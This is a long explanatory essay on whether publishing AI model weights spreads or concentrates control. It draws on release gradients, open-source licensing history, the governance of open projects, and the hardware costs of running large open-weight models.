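# Does open release of AI models distribute or concentrate control over powerful technology?

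## What is an open release, and what counts as control?

In an open release, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have all released models this way. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to the models, as OpenAI and Google do with their strongest models.

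Supporters of open release believe it spreads power that a few companies and governments would otherwise hold. Critics reply that those companies and governments keep the sources of that power, or that open release spreads the means of harm without making anyone accountable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University traced much of the disagreement to different priorities. Someone who cares most about research and someone who cares most about security can reach opposite conclusions from the same uncertain evidence. People also mean different things by power. For example, a student who runs a model on a laptop gains some control over it, but no say in what its developer builds next.

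### Training a model and running it

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, the developer gives the network examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make later outputs more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first round of training that uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call such chips, and time on them, compute. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

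Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as legal drafts or medical notes. It changes the weights, and with them the model's behaviour, and costs far less than the original training. Inference is the use of a trained model. Processors combine a user's question with the weights to produce an answer, leaving the weights unchanged. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only those outputs, so a competitor can attempt it without the stronger model's weights.

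Training a model is expensive, but the result is a file of weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the weights of DeepSeek v3, a large model from late 2024, take up about 1.3 terabytes, so they fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone who copies the file gets the trained model without paying for the training, but running a model of that size takes a server that few people own.

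Most people never handle such a file. When they use ChatGPT, their words go to OpenAI's servers, which run inference and send back only the answer. OpenAI surrounds the model with filters, user accounts and other software. It can log requests, block a user, change the model or retire it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that the regular retirement of closed models has already damaged research, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available.

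A person who holds the weights can instead run the model on their own hardware, rent cloud machines for it, or pay another firm to host it. A hosting firm still handles the user's data, but it need not be the developer. Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set models with public weights apart: more people can get access to them, users can alter them more deeply, users can run them locally, the developer cannot take access back, and the developer cannot see or police what users do. They trace both the benefits and the risks of open release to these properties.

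### From fully closed to fully open

There are many options between a secret model and complete publication. Solaiman (2023) arranged them in six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and Bengio and colleagues use a later version with seven. The table follows the seven-level version, with an example from Solaiman in the last row. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model.

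| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adjust the model, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
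| Open weights | Download the model, run it and alter it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study the training, within the licence's terms | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Models in the first four rows are closed. In everyday speech, "open source" covers all the rest. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which combination of components the developer makes public, which is a reason to use the term more carefully.

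Some developers open a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with hosted access, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Other developers restrict who may download the model. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) report in *Democratising AI* that the weights were on a public file-sharing network a week later. Solaiman considers such restrictions unreliable because anyone with access can pass the file on, though they do slow its spread. Structured access avoids this weakness by letting chosen users use the model under conditions while the weights stay with the developer.

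According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, 51% of the 96 models that the software-industry research firm was following in 2026 were open in some fashion. Developers change how open they are from one model to the next. OpenAI opened GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and returned to open weights in 2025 with gpt-oss. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba moved towards openness with the previously closed Qwen 3.8-Max, releasing a small version of it under a standard open-source licence.

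### Open weights and open source

In software, open source has a settled meaning. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into a program that people can hardly read. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition, requires the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. A model has no exact counterpart to source code, so in 2024 the organisation issued a separate definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Weights released alone do not meet the definition, even if they are called only "open source weights".

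Very few prominent models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the data recipe that the definition calls for. It also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. In earlier trials of the definition, volunteers passed a handful of models, including Pythia and OLMo from non-profit laboratories and Google's T5. They failed Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral because these models lacked components or had incompatible legal terms.

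Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's figures have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. As the Initiative noted in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), this does not mean that they meet its AI definition.

Some people in the open-source movement think even that definition is too lax, because a developer can satisfy it without releasing all the training data. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative answers that privacy law often prevents hospitals from sharing patient records, and that a text in the public domain in one country may be copyrighted in another. It argues that requiring developers to release all their data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The definition therefore requires developers to share whatever data they legally can, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail.

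Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that the missing material matters a great deal. With the weights alone, an engineer can fine-tune a model to write lyrics in the style of a particular composer, but cannot retrain it from scratch or move it to a different network design, because the weights hold only a compressed remnant of the data. Nobel and colleagues conclude that developers cannot create a true fork, an independent version that starts from a copy and then develops separately. Nor can they send improvements back to the original project, a practice on which software such as the Linux operating system depends. The Open Source Initiative takes a milder view, holding that practitioners do not necessarily go back to the training data when they modify a finished model. These views are compatible, since the missing data may hardly affect someone who wants to adapt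 a model but would hinder someone trying to overtake its developer.

Licences can restrict a release further. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission, and it listed forbidden uses for everyone else. It is unclear how enforceable these terms are because the law is unsettled on whether copyright covers model weights, as RedMonk notes.

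### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, sites for sharing code and models, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In 2026 someone used Hugging Face to post *Mage-Flow*, an unaltered copy of another Microsoft model that had disappeared from the site, and cited the original licence as permission.

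Google had the same problem in late 2025, when it removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, during a dispute with the US senator Marsha Blackburn over defamatory output. Blackburn objected in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. She was a party to the dispute, but her point is technically correct.

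Bengio and colleagues observe that removing a model from hosting sites will still keep many casual wrongdoers from finding it, but not determined ones. A developer that has published weights also cannot correct a flaw for all users at once, as the operator of a closed model can. It can only offer a new version and hope that people switch.

A developer can no longer withhold a model once it has published it, so waiting keeps both options available. OpenAI held back GPT-2 and released it later, but it could not have withdrawn the model after releasing it. Every developer can still keep its next model closed.

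### Six kinds of control

Control over a model consists of at least six powers: using it, changing it, denying it to others, deciding what is built next, collecting the income, and holding its makers accountable. An invented example shows how differently a release can affect these powers. A company named Alder trains a language model called Wren. In one version, Alder keeps Wren closed and sells access through a website and an API. In the other, it publishes the weights under a licence that permits almost any use.

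While Wren is closed, people can use it only with Alder's consent and at Alder's price. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to outside firms has to do without it. After an open release, the hospital can install Wren on its own servers, and so can anyone else with the processors and the skill. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model's availability and its accessibility. A published model may be available but not accessible to people who lack the machines, the expertise or a usable interface.

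Open release also spreads the power to change Wren. If Wren is closed, Alder decides how it behaves, and customers can fine-tune it only if Alder offers that service, within Alder's rules. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as unilateral control over what counts as acceptable behaviour, and compare the position of AI models in public life with that of social media platforms. Once the weights are released, the hospital can train Wren on its own notes, a university can adapt it to a minority language, and a fraudster can remove the training that makes it refuse to write scam letters. The company still has influence, because every altered version starts from a model shaped by Alder's selection of data and any blind spots that came with it.

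The owner of a closed Wren can deny access to one customer, a whole country or everybody, and a government with authority over Alder can order it to do so. Publishing the model mostly destroys this power rather than passing it to the public. Cloud companies and hosting sites retain some of it because they can refuse to carry Wren, but nobody can easily deny the model to someone who already has the file and a machine to run it.

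Either way, only Alder decides what Wren 2 will be and whether to publish it. Outsiders can decide what to make out of Wren, but its weights don't come with Alder's training data, code, engineers or compute. Nobel and colleagues make this point about Llama 2, arguing that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have built Llama 3 from it. A rival with enough data and compute could train a competing model from scratch, but it could have done that without the release.

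If Wren is closed, Alder earns money even when other firms build the products, because those firms pay Alder for each request. After an open release, any hosting company can sell access to Wren and keep the proceeds. Alder might use the licence to limit this, as Meta did by requiring the largest companies to ask for permission. Who ends up with the money then depends on the markets for hosting and hardware.

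The power to hold Alder accountable for Wren belongs to the people the model harms and to the courts and regulators that act for them. If Wren is closed, they have one company to pursue, and that company can keep records and correct the model for everyone, but they also depend on it for much of the evidence. If Wren is open, independent researchers can examine the weights, which makes some flaws easier to prove. But if the fraudster's altered copy, running on a rented server, helps empty someone's bank account, Alder can blame the fraudster, whom the police may never find. Bengio and colleagues report that it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

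### What "democratising AI" can mean

Companies that release models often say they are democratising AI. Seger and colleagues found four meanings in the phrase: democratising the use of AI, its development, the profits from it, or its governance, by which they mean influence over decisions about how AI is used, built and shared, and by whom.

These kinds of democratisation match some of the six powers more closely than others. Democratising use extends the power to use a model. Democratising development extends the power to change a model and, at its most ambitious, gives people a part in deciding what to build. The BLOOM project went that far. Over a year, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world developed a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits concerns income, but the methods that Seger and colleagues discuss are mainly taxes and donations. One is a binding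 promise by AI firms to give away part of their profits if those pass a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. A developer could keep that promise without publishing any weights. Democratising governance covers the three remaining powers, which are denial, the choice of what comes next, and holding developers to account.

Seger and colleagues give democratic governance of AI precedence over wider use, development and profit-sharing. They argue that each of these three can do good or harm, so its value depends on whether it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having it, and a user could design new poisons with it. The public might reasonably prefer to distribute the medicines but restrict the tool, in which case democratic governance would lead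 to fewer people using the AI.

Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, count the spread of decision-making power as a benefit of open release, because people who alter a model need not accept its developer's view of how it should behave. But each holder of Wren decides only how their own copy behaves and has no vote on the others. The person with the empty bank account may never have had a copy. Where the effects of a choice stay with the user, as with the language a model writes in or the subjects it will discuss, individual choice achieves much of what governance is meant to achieve, but it does little to protect third parties. Collective decisions also have weaknesses, which Seger and colleagues acknowledge: national procedures do not apply abroad, and open consultations mostly reflect the views of those who choose to take part.

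Concentration, the degree to which a few people, firms or states hold a kind of control, therefore has to be judged separately for each kind. Using and fine-tuning Wren requires the weights and some compute. Planning its successor requires data, staff and compute on the scale of the original training, none of which come with the downloaded weights. After the release, a million people can have Wren while a few executives at Alder decide what Wren 2 will be.

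The decision to publish can itself be just as concentrated. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended the release of Stable Diffusion by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology. His own company made the decision to release the model, and Seger and colleagues note that he was not addressing who should make such an important decision.

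## What does open-source culture assume about power?

Mostly between the 1980s and the early 2000s, programmers developed the belief that publishing software takes power away from central authorities. Defenders of open AI release still borrow those programmers' terms and examples. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for releasing the company's Llama models, he compared them to Linux. Nobel and colleagues point out that Linux runs most phones and web servers.

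Those programmers disagreed about whether they were pursuing justice, privacy or simply better software, but their writings rest on similar assumptions about what power is and how people get it. The assumptions suited programs that one person could run, read and rewrite on an ordinary computer. They were less accurate about the projects that produced those programs, and they fit large AI models even less well.

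### The founding texts

The American programmer Richard Stallman started the free software movement in 1983. By "free" he means liberty, not price. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* (2015), he lists four freedoms that a program's users need: to run it for any purpose, to study and change its source code, to pass on exact copies, and to pass on their modified versions. He argues that if users lack any of these, the developer controls the program and, through it, the users. Stallman considers this unjust in itself, and adds that it tempts developers to mistreat people. One of his examples is Amazon's Kindle e-book reader, which has a back door that can erase books.

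Stallman writes that users with all four freedoms control a program "both individually and collectively". He uses "collectively" to mean only that any group of users can exchange copies and improvements. Nobody in the group has to accept a majority decision, and the group has no say over anyone else's copy.

Stallman also objects to programs that do a user's work on someone else's server, because the server's operator then controls that work. A closed AI model fits this description. But he sees no wrong in writing a program and keeping it private. By his reasoning, Alder, the invented company from the previous section, would be wrong to sell access to a closed Wren, but not to keep Wren private.

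In *Freedom or Power?*, Kuhn and Stallman distinguish freedom from power, which software companies tend to conflate. They define freedom as the ability to make decisions that mainly affect yourself, and power as the ability to make decisions that affect others more than you. A developer who chooses a restrictive licence is therefore exercising power, even if the developer calls it freedom of choice.

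Eric Raymond, another American programmer, made a more practical case in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). In his cathedral model, a small team builds software in isolation and releases it when it is ready. In the bazaar model, the leader releases unfinished versions early and often, and strangers find faults and send in fixes. Raymond tested this method, which he had seen work for Linux, on his own email program, fetchmail, and judged it a success. He likened the Linux world to a free market, in which "selfish agents" compete for reputation and together produce a better order than any planner could. In *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998), he ruled out the pursuit of power as a motive for programmers because "you can't coerce effectively over a network connection". He was treating power as coercion, which leaves out the influence of whoever decides which contributions to accept.

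The cypherpunks, a group of programmers who campaigned for privacy in the early 1990s, worried more about governments. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Eric Hughes wrote that people could not expect states or corporations to grant them privacy out of kindness, and would have to defend it themselves with encryption. The cypherpunks would write the software and give it away worldwide, knowing that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. They wanted the irreversibility that critics of open release regard as its main danger. Hughes called encryption "fundamentally a private act", though he thought privacy would spread only if people adopted these systems together, as part of a social contract.

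In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler explained why volunteers could compete with companies. He called their method peer production, in which many people cooperate on a project without taking orders from a manager or responding to market prices. Its advantage is in matching people to tasks, because individuals know their own talents and interests better than any manager does and often choose suitable work if a project lets them.

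The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, who did fieldwork among the Debian operating system's volunteer developers, places open-source culture within the liberal tradition. In *Coding Freedom* (2013), she describes hackers, in the older sense of enthusiastic programmers, as people who prize free speech, personal skill and judgement on merit. Liberal societies also protect intellectual property, which hackers challenged on free-speech grounds by arguing that code is speech. Many of them had little interest in other political questions.

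### Five assumptions

These writers mostly assumed that power means control over one's own tools, that giving people equal permission gives them roughly equal power, and that the right to fork a project restrains its leaders. They also assumed that ordinary law can deal with the harm users do, and that copying and contributing require few resources.

Command of one's tools is only part of what power means. Political theorists distinguish power to do things from power over other people. A good saw increases a carpenter's power to build, while an employer who can fire the carpenter has power over them. The four freedoms increase users' power to do things and remove one form of power over them, the developer's.

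The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps explain why Stallman objects even to harmless proprietary programs. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. People are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In the same way, a user whose software behaves well still depends on the developer's goodwill. Competition between developers does not solve this problem because, as Kuhn and Stallman write, "A choice of masters is not freedom."

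Pettit's remedy relies largely on laws and public institutions through which people can contest decisions that affect them, whereas Stallman's gives each user control of the tool. Stallman's remedy helps only if the person at risk is also the user. Suppose an employer uses free software to screen job applications. The employer has all four freedoms, including the freedom to run the program for any purpose. A rejected applicant can download the same program and change it, but can't change the copy the employer used. By Kuhn and Stallman's definition, the employer is exercising power, and the four freedoms don't limit it.

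Equal permission also doesn't guarantee equal power. A free licence gives the same rights to a professional programmer and to someone who has never programmed. Kuhn and Stallman acknowledge that few people program regularly, but want freedom for all users. In software, this gap in skill is often manageable, because someone who cannot fix a program can learn how, pay a programmer, or wait for another user to share a repair. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in 2026 that a program's design can matter more than its licence. Unix, a predecessor of Linux, attracted collaborators under a proprietary licence because it consisted of small tools that fitted together. OpenOffice, an open-source office suite built as one large block, never attracted much of a community.

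The right to fork is meant to restrain leaders by letting dissatisfied contributors copy the project and leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. A fork is an unusually strong form of exit because the people who leave take a copy of the whole product with them.

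Yet Raymond observed that major projects almost never split. Programmers accepted a fork only in dire need, and those who started one had to rename the project and justify themselves at length. Forks could be rare because leaders feared them and behaved well, or because they were too risky to be much of a threat. A fork divides the contributors, and usually only one version keeps a large following. Hirschman also warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality, and who might have led the protest, may leave first. Even after a successful fork, both projects may have unelected leaders.

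Stallman defends the assumption about harm in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), where he opposes any licence term that forbids particular uses. He argues that a ban on fraud would be unnecessary because fraud is already a crime, and that a ban on torture would fail because a state that tortures people will ignore the licence and its courts will dismiss any lawsuit. People also disagree about what to ban. The animal rights group PETA proposed a licence against causing pain to vertebrates, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. If every developer added their own ban, users would have to check the licences of hundreds of components before starting a task. He compares software to a pen, and says nobody thinks pen makers should control what people write, even though someone could use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident.

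This is a good argument against policing behaviour through licences, but a less convincing one for making anything useful available to everyone, because the comparison with a pen depends on how much damage one person can do with the tool. Criminal law mostly acts after the event, so it works best when the harm is limited and the police can find the culprit. Stallman does allow developers one kind of influence, which is to leave out functions they dislike. Developers of general-purpose AI models have less of this influence, because training produces many abilities that nobody chose individually.

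These writers most openly assume that copying software and contributing to it are cheap and easy. Stallman, who founded the GNU Project to write a free operating system, contrasts software with chairs, sandwiches and gasoline, which are all much harder to copy and change. Benkler expected peer production to do best where computers and communication are cheap, leaving human skill as the scarce resource. The work must also divide into pieces small enough for a volunteer, and somebody must be able to combine them with little effort. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond calls cheap internet access a necessary condition for Linux. He also concedes that bazaar-style development can hardly start a project from nothing, since the founder has to bring something that already runs. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, was able to do this for Linux with a home computer.

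These assumptions are individualist because they place power with one person who has one copy. The writers also cared about other people. Stallman wanted schools to teach children to share software, and Benkler described a commons, a resource open to all. But in their picture, people cooperate voluntarily and can leave at any time. This leaves little room for decisions that bind everyone, or for the interests of people who never use the software but have to live with its effects.

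### Who holds power inside open projects

In 1970 the American feminist Jo Freeman wrote about women's groups that had rejected formal leadership as oppressive. She argued that every group has a structure and can choose only whether that structure is formal. Without stated rules, friends who talk between meetings end up making the decisions, and other members cannot see how this happens or vote them out.

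Raymond, a champion of the bazaar, described something similar in open-source software. The licences allow anyone to change a program and distribute the result, but by custom each project has owners, and only they may issue the official version. Contributors and users gather around that version, and its owners decide what goes into it. A programmer can become an owner by founding a project, by receiving it from the previous owner, or by taking over an abandoned one after giving public notice. Raymond compares these customs to the common law of land and to John Locke's theory of property, in which people acquire unowned land by working on it.

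The media scholar Nathan Schneider has called the usual arrangement of online communities "implicit feudalism". In a 2021 article, he traced it to the software they run on, which typically lets founders and their appointees delete posts and expel members but gives members no power to remove the founders. A community can hold elections, but the result takes effect only if the person with the administrator's password respects it.

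In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested whether the sociologist Robert Michels's century-old "iron law of oligarchy" applies to open online communities. The law holds that as democratic organisations grow, a small group of leaders takes control and begins to pursue its own interests. Shaw and Hill studied wikis, websites that volunteers write together, on the commercial host Wikia. Wikis looked like a favourable case for democracy because the software sets no limit on the number of administrators and adding one requires no extra resources.

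Shaw and Hill ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors, took the top 1%, and discarded those with corrupted records. This left 683 wikis with about 33 million edits between 2004 and 2010. Under Michels's theory, as a wiki attracted contributors, it would become less likely to appoint new administrators, and existing administrators would do more of the editing on pages about rules and policy and undo more of the work of experienced contributors. To exclude vandals, Shaw and Hill counted people as experienced only if they had made at least five edits that stood and had no more than a quarter of their edits undone. They controlled for each wiki's age, size and level of activity.

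All three predictions held. Each time the number of contributors grew 2.7-fold, the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week fell by 19%. On a wiki about Seattle, membership grew steadily until 2010, but no new administrator joined after late 2005. The other two effects were small. Shaw and Hill's published coefficients imply that doubling the number of contributors went with roughly 2% more policy edits by administrators and 3% more reversals of experienced contributors' work. Their text describes much larger effects, apparently because they converted the coefficients incorrectly. They acknowledge that members might not notice changes on this scale, and that some wikis remained fairly democratic.

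The study is good evidence that letting everyone contribute does not by itself spread authority. It is weaker evidence about software, because many of the wikis covered games and television shows, and all of them depended on one company's platform. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) still treated it as an open question whether open-source software projects develop conventional power structures. Some clearly have, including Linux and Ubuntu, another operating system. Neither ever claimed to be a democracy, and programmers have long called the leaders of such projects "benevolent dictators for life".

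In many smaller projects, by contrast, hardly anyone wants the job. In 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed his work from npm, a company's registry of JavaScript code, after a dispute over a name. One of his programs was just eleven lines and added padding to text, but so many others relied on it that software builds failed around the world. Within hours npm restored it without his consent. Koçulu could disrupt thousands of strangers' work, but the company hosting the code could overrule him.

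A more serious case came to light in 2024. XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux, depended on one tired volunteer, Lasse Collin. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful contributions while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share control. After gaining a maintainer's rights, Jia Tan hid a back door in the program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logins on his machine were taking half a second too long. Open code helped Freund trace the fault, as Raymond would have predicted, but almost nobody had inspected the program before then, even though anyone could have.

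### The collective side of the culture

Open-source programmers also built institutions, which is a good reply to the charge of individualism. The best known is copyleft, a legal device that Stallman used in the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may change a GPL program, but whoever distributes the changed version must supply its source code and give its recipients the same freedoms. Kuhn and Stallman compare the licence to the Bill of Rights. Copyright law gives them power over users whether they want it or not, and they use it to stop anyone else from dominating those users. Copyleft comes closer to Pettit's remedy, because it is a binding rule that limits what each person may do in order to protect later users.

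Copyleft has gaps. A company that runs a modified GPL program on its own servers, without distributing it, does not have to publish its changes, although a stricter version of the licence closes this loophole. Many popular open-source licences have no copyleft rule. Copyleft also protects everyone's right to the code without giving anyone a vote on the project's direction.

Debian's developers adopted a constitution in 1998. Under it, they elect a project leader every year and can overrule or recall that leader by a general vote, but no one has to do work they do not want to do. Python, a programming language, also turned to elections. Its founder, Guido van Rossum, gave up the role of benevolent dictator in 2018, worn out by a dispute over a new feature, and its core developers replaced him with an elected council of five.

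Foundations serve a similar purpose for other projects by holding trademarks and money that would otherwise belong to a founder or a company. Members of the Apache Software Foundation elect its board. At the Linux Foundation, companies pay for membership and the largest contributors get board seats, so control is shared, but far from equally. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now hosts the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic developed for connecting AI applications to tools and data. O'Reilly considers this at least a partial guarantee of the standard's independence.

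These examples show that open-source culture is about institutions as well as individuals. They also suggest that permission and the threat of a fork were not enough, since several of the most important projects added elections, written rules and shared ownership. But these institutions mainly govern contributors. Only Debian's developers can vote, not the far larger number of people who use Debian or systems based on it. A company that publishes model weights under an open-source licence grants the culture's permissions but need not adopt any of its institutions.

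### How weights differ from source code

Stallman writes in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that a program without its source code is "a series of numbers". The same description fits a model's weights. But people can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, without understanding the numbers, and nothing comparable exists for an ordinary program without its source code. Weights therefore give their holder more power than such a program does, but less than the program's source code would.

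The difference is greatest when something goes wrong. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can often trace it to particular lines of code and see why they fail. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a language model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Without the data, outsiders can train the model to avoid the word, but they can only guess at the cause and cannot correct it.

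The chipmakers Intel and AMD regularly contribute changes that make Linux work well on their processors, and everyone who uses those processors benefits. Users of an open-weight model cannot easily contribute improvements in this way, partly because, as Nobel and colleagues explain, someone who alters the weights cannot reliably predict how the change will affect the rest of the model's behaviour. Users also have to repeat their adaptations when the developer trains a new model. Apple, by contrast, could build macOS on open-source software and develop that software in its own direction, because it had the source code.

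The boundary is less sharp than Nobel and colleagues suggest. A company with its own data and plenty of compute can keep training a downloaded model until it differs greatly from the original, though few users have those resources.

Many users never alter the weights. O'Reilly quotes Addy Osmani, a software engineer, as saying that "Almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights", although they constantly rewrite the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The old habits of open source survive in this work because the software is ordinary code and text that people can read, exchange and fork. Much of it also works with closed models, so developers can gain some power to change an AI product without an open release. They may be losing some of that power, because O'Reilly reports a complaint that with each new version, the leading model developers move more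 of a product's behaviour into the weights, where outsiders cannot see or edit it.

Open-source culture also assumes that contributing is cheap, which is not true of training a model. Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, argues in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that open-source software worked because its builders owned what they needed to produce it, namely a laptop, an internet connection and time. Benkler opened his essay with the absurd-sounding idea of a government in the heyday of General Motors backing volunteers who wanted to build cars. Volunteers could write software without a car factory, but they need something like one to train a frontier model. Some of the work still suits them, such as collecting data in a minority language or testing a model for faults, but they cannot easily divide the main training run among their home computers. BLOOM had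 a thousand volunteers and still needed a French public supercomputer.

Running a published model takes compute as well as permission, so giving everyone equal permission is worth less than it was for software. The European think tank Open Future wrote in *In the grip of the paradox of open* (2023) that AI researchers without support from large technology companies often could not afford the "freedom to run the code".

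Copyleft does not transfer easily to AI models either. Stasenko says "there is no GPL for weights" and warns that if the data and training methods stay secret, a community depends on a gift that the company can withdraw. The company can only do this with future models, however. Copyleft also relies on copyright, which may not cover weights.

Finally, the threat of a fork constrains a model's developer less than it constrains the leader of a software project. Dissatisfied contributors to Linux could take the entire code and carry on without Torvalds. Alder's customers can keep the old Wren if they dislike Wren 2, but if they want a better successor, most of them would have to turn to another company that can afford to train one.

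## Who can use a large model once its weights are public?

Running a published model takes memory, processors, electricity and skill, and adapting it also takes data. The amount needed depends mainly on the number of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters runs on a gaming computer. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot published in July 2026, needs at least a server that rents for about $760,000 a year.

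### From a file to a working model

Processors work quickly only on weights in the fast memory attached to them, so the weights have to fit there. The space they take is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Many developers publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Rounding them to 4 bits, or half a byte, saves three quarters of the space and usually costs a little accuracy. At that precision:

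- 8 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes
- 2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

Moonshot AI itself chose 4-bit precision for Kimi K3 and prepared the model for it during fine-tuning, according to the company's *Kimi K3* (2026). The files that the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded came to 1.56 terabytes, which is more than 4 bits per number would require. About 0.09 terabytes of the difference comes from a scaling factor that the 4-bit format adds for each block of 32 numbers. The rest is because Moonshot used 4 bits only for the parts of the model called routed experts, as the inventory in Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* shows.

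Experts are blocks of the network that handle different inputs. For each token, which is a word or piece of a word, Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 routed experts. The official model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion parameters used per token, under 4% of the total. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts. Someone could leave the weights on an ordinary solid-state drive and read them as needed. But 104 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 52 gigabytes, and a good drive would need about seven seconds to read that much for each token, so a 500-word answer could take more than an hour.

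At 16 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes of memory and needs a card such as Nvidia's 24-gigabyte RTX 4090. At lower precision, it can fit on a 12-gigabyte gaming card such as the RTX 3060.

Kimi K3 needs data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, gives eight GB300s as the minimum on Nvidia hardware and recommends several servers for production traffic. Each GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold 2.3 terabytes. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that the model did not fit on one server of the older B200 GPUs but did fit on one with B300s.

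The model also needs memory for every conversation in progress. On SemiAnalysis's B300 server, the remaining memory held about 3.25 million tokens. In the coding sessions that the analysts replayed on it, a typical request contained 142,000 tokens. Total output stopped rising beyond about eight simultaneous sessions because the server kept discarding stored text and having to process it again. Moonshot recommends a much larger set-up of 64 or more processors because the model runs more efficiently when many processors can exchange data quickly.

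### What the machines cost

A B300 rented for $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). For the small model, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed an RTX 3060 from $0.027 an hour in September. The table applies these prices to machines running all year.

| Set-up | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
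|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 1 RTX 3060 | $0.03 | about $240 |
| Kimi K3, smallest Nvidia set-up | 8 B300s | $87 | about $760,000 |
| Kimi K3, as Moonshot recommends | 64 B300s | $694 | about $6.1 million |

Rents change quickly. According to computedesk's *What does a B300 cost?*, a B300 rented for around $4.03 an hour in April. At that rate, the smallest set-up would have cost about $280,000 a year. The two outlets may not measure prices in the same way, but a gap this large suggests that rents have risen steeply.

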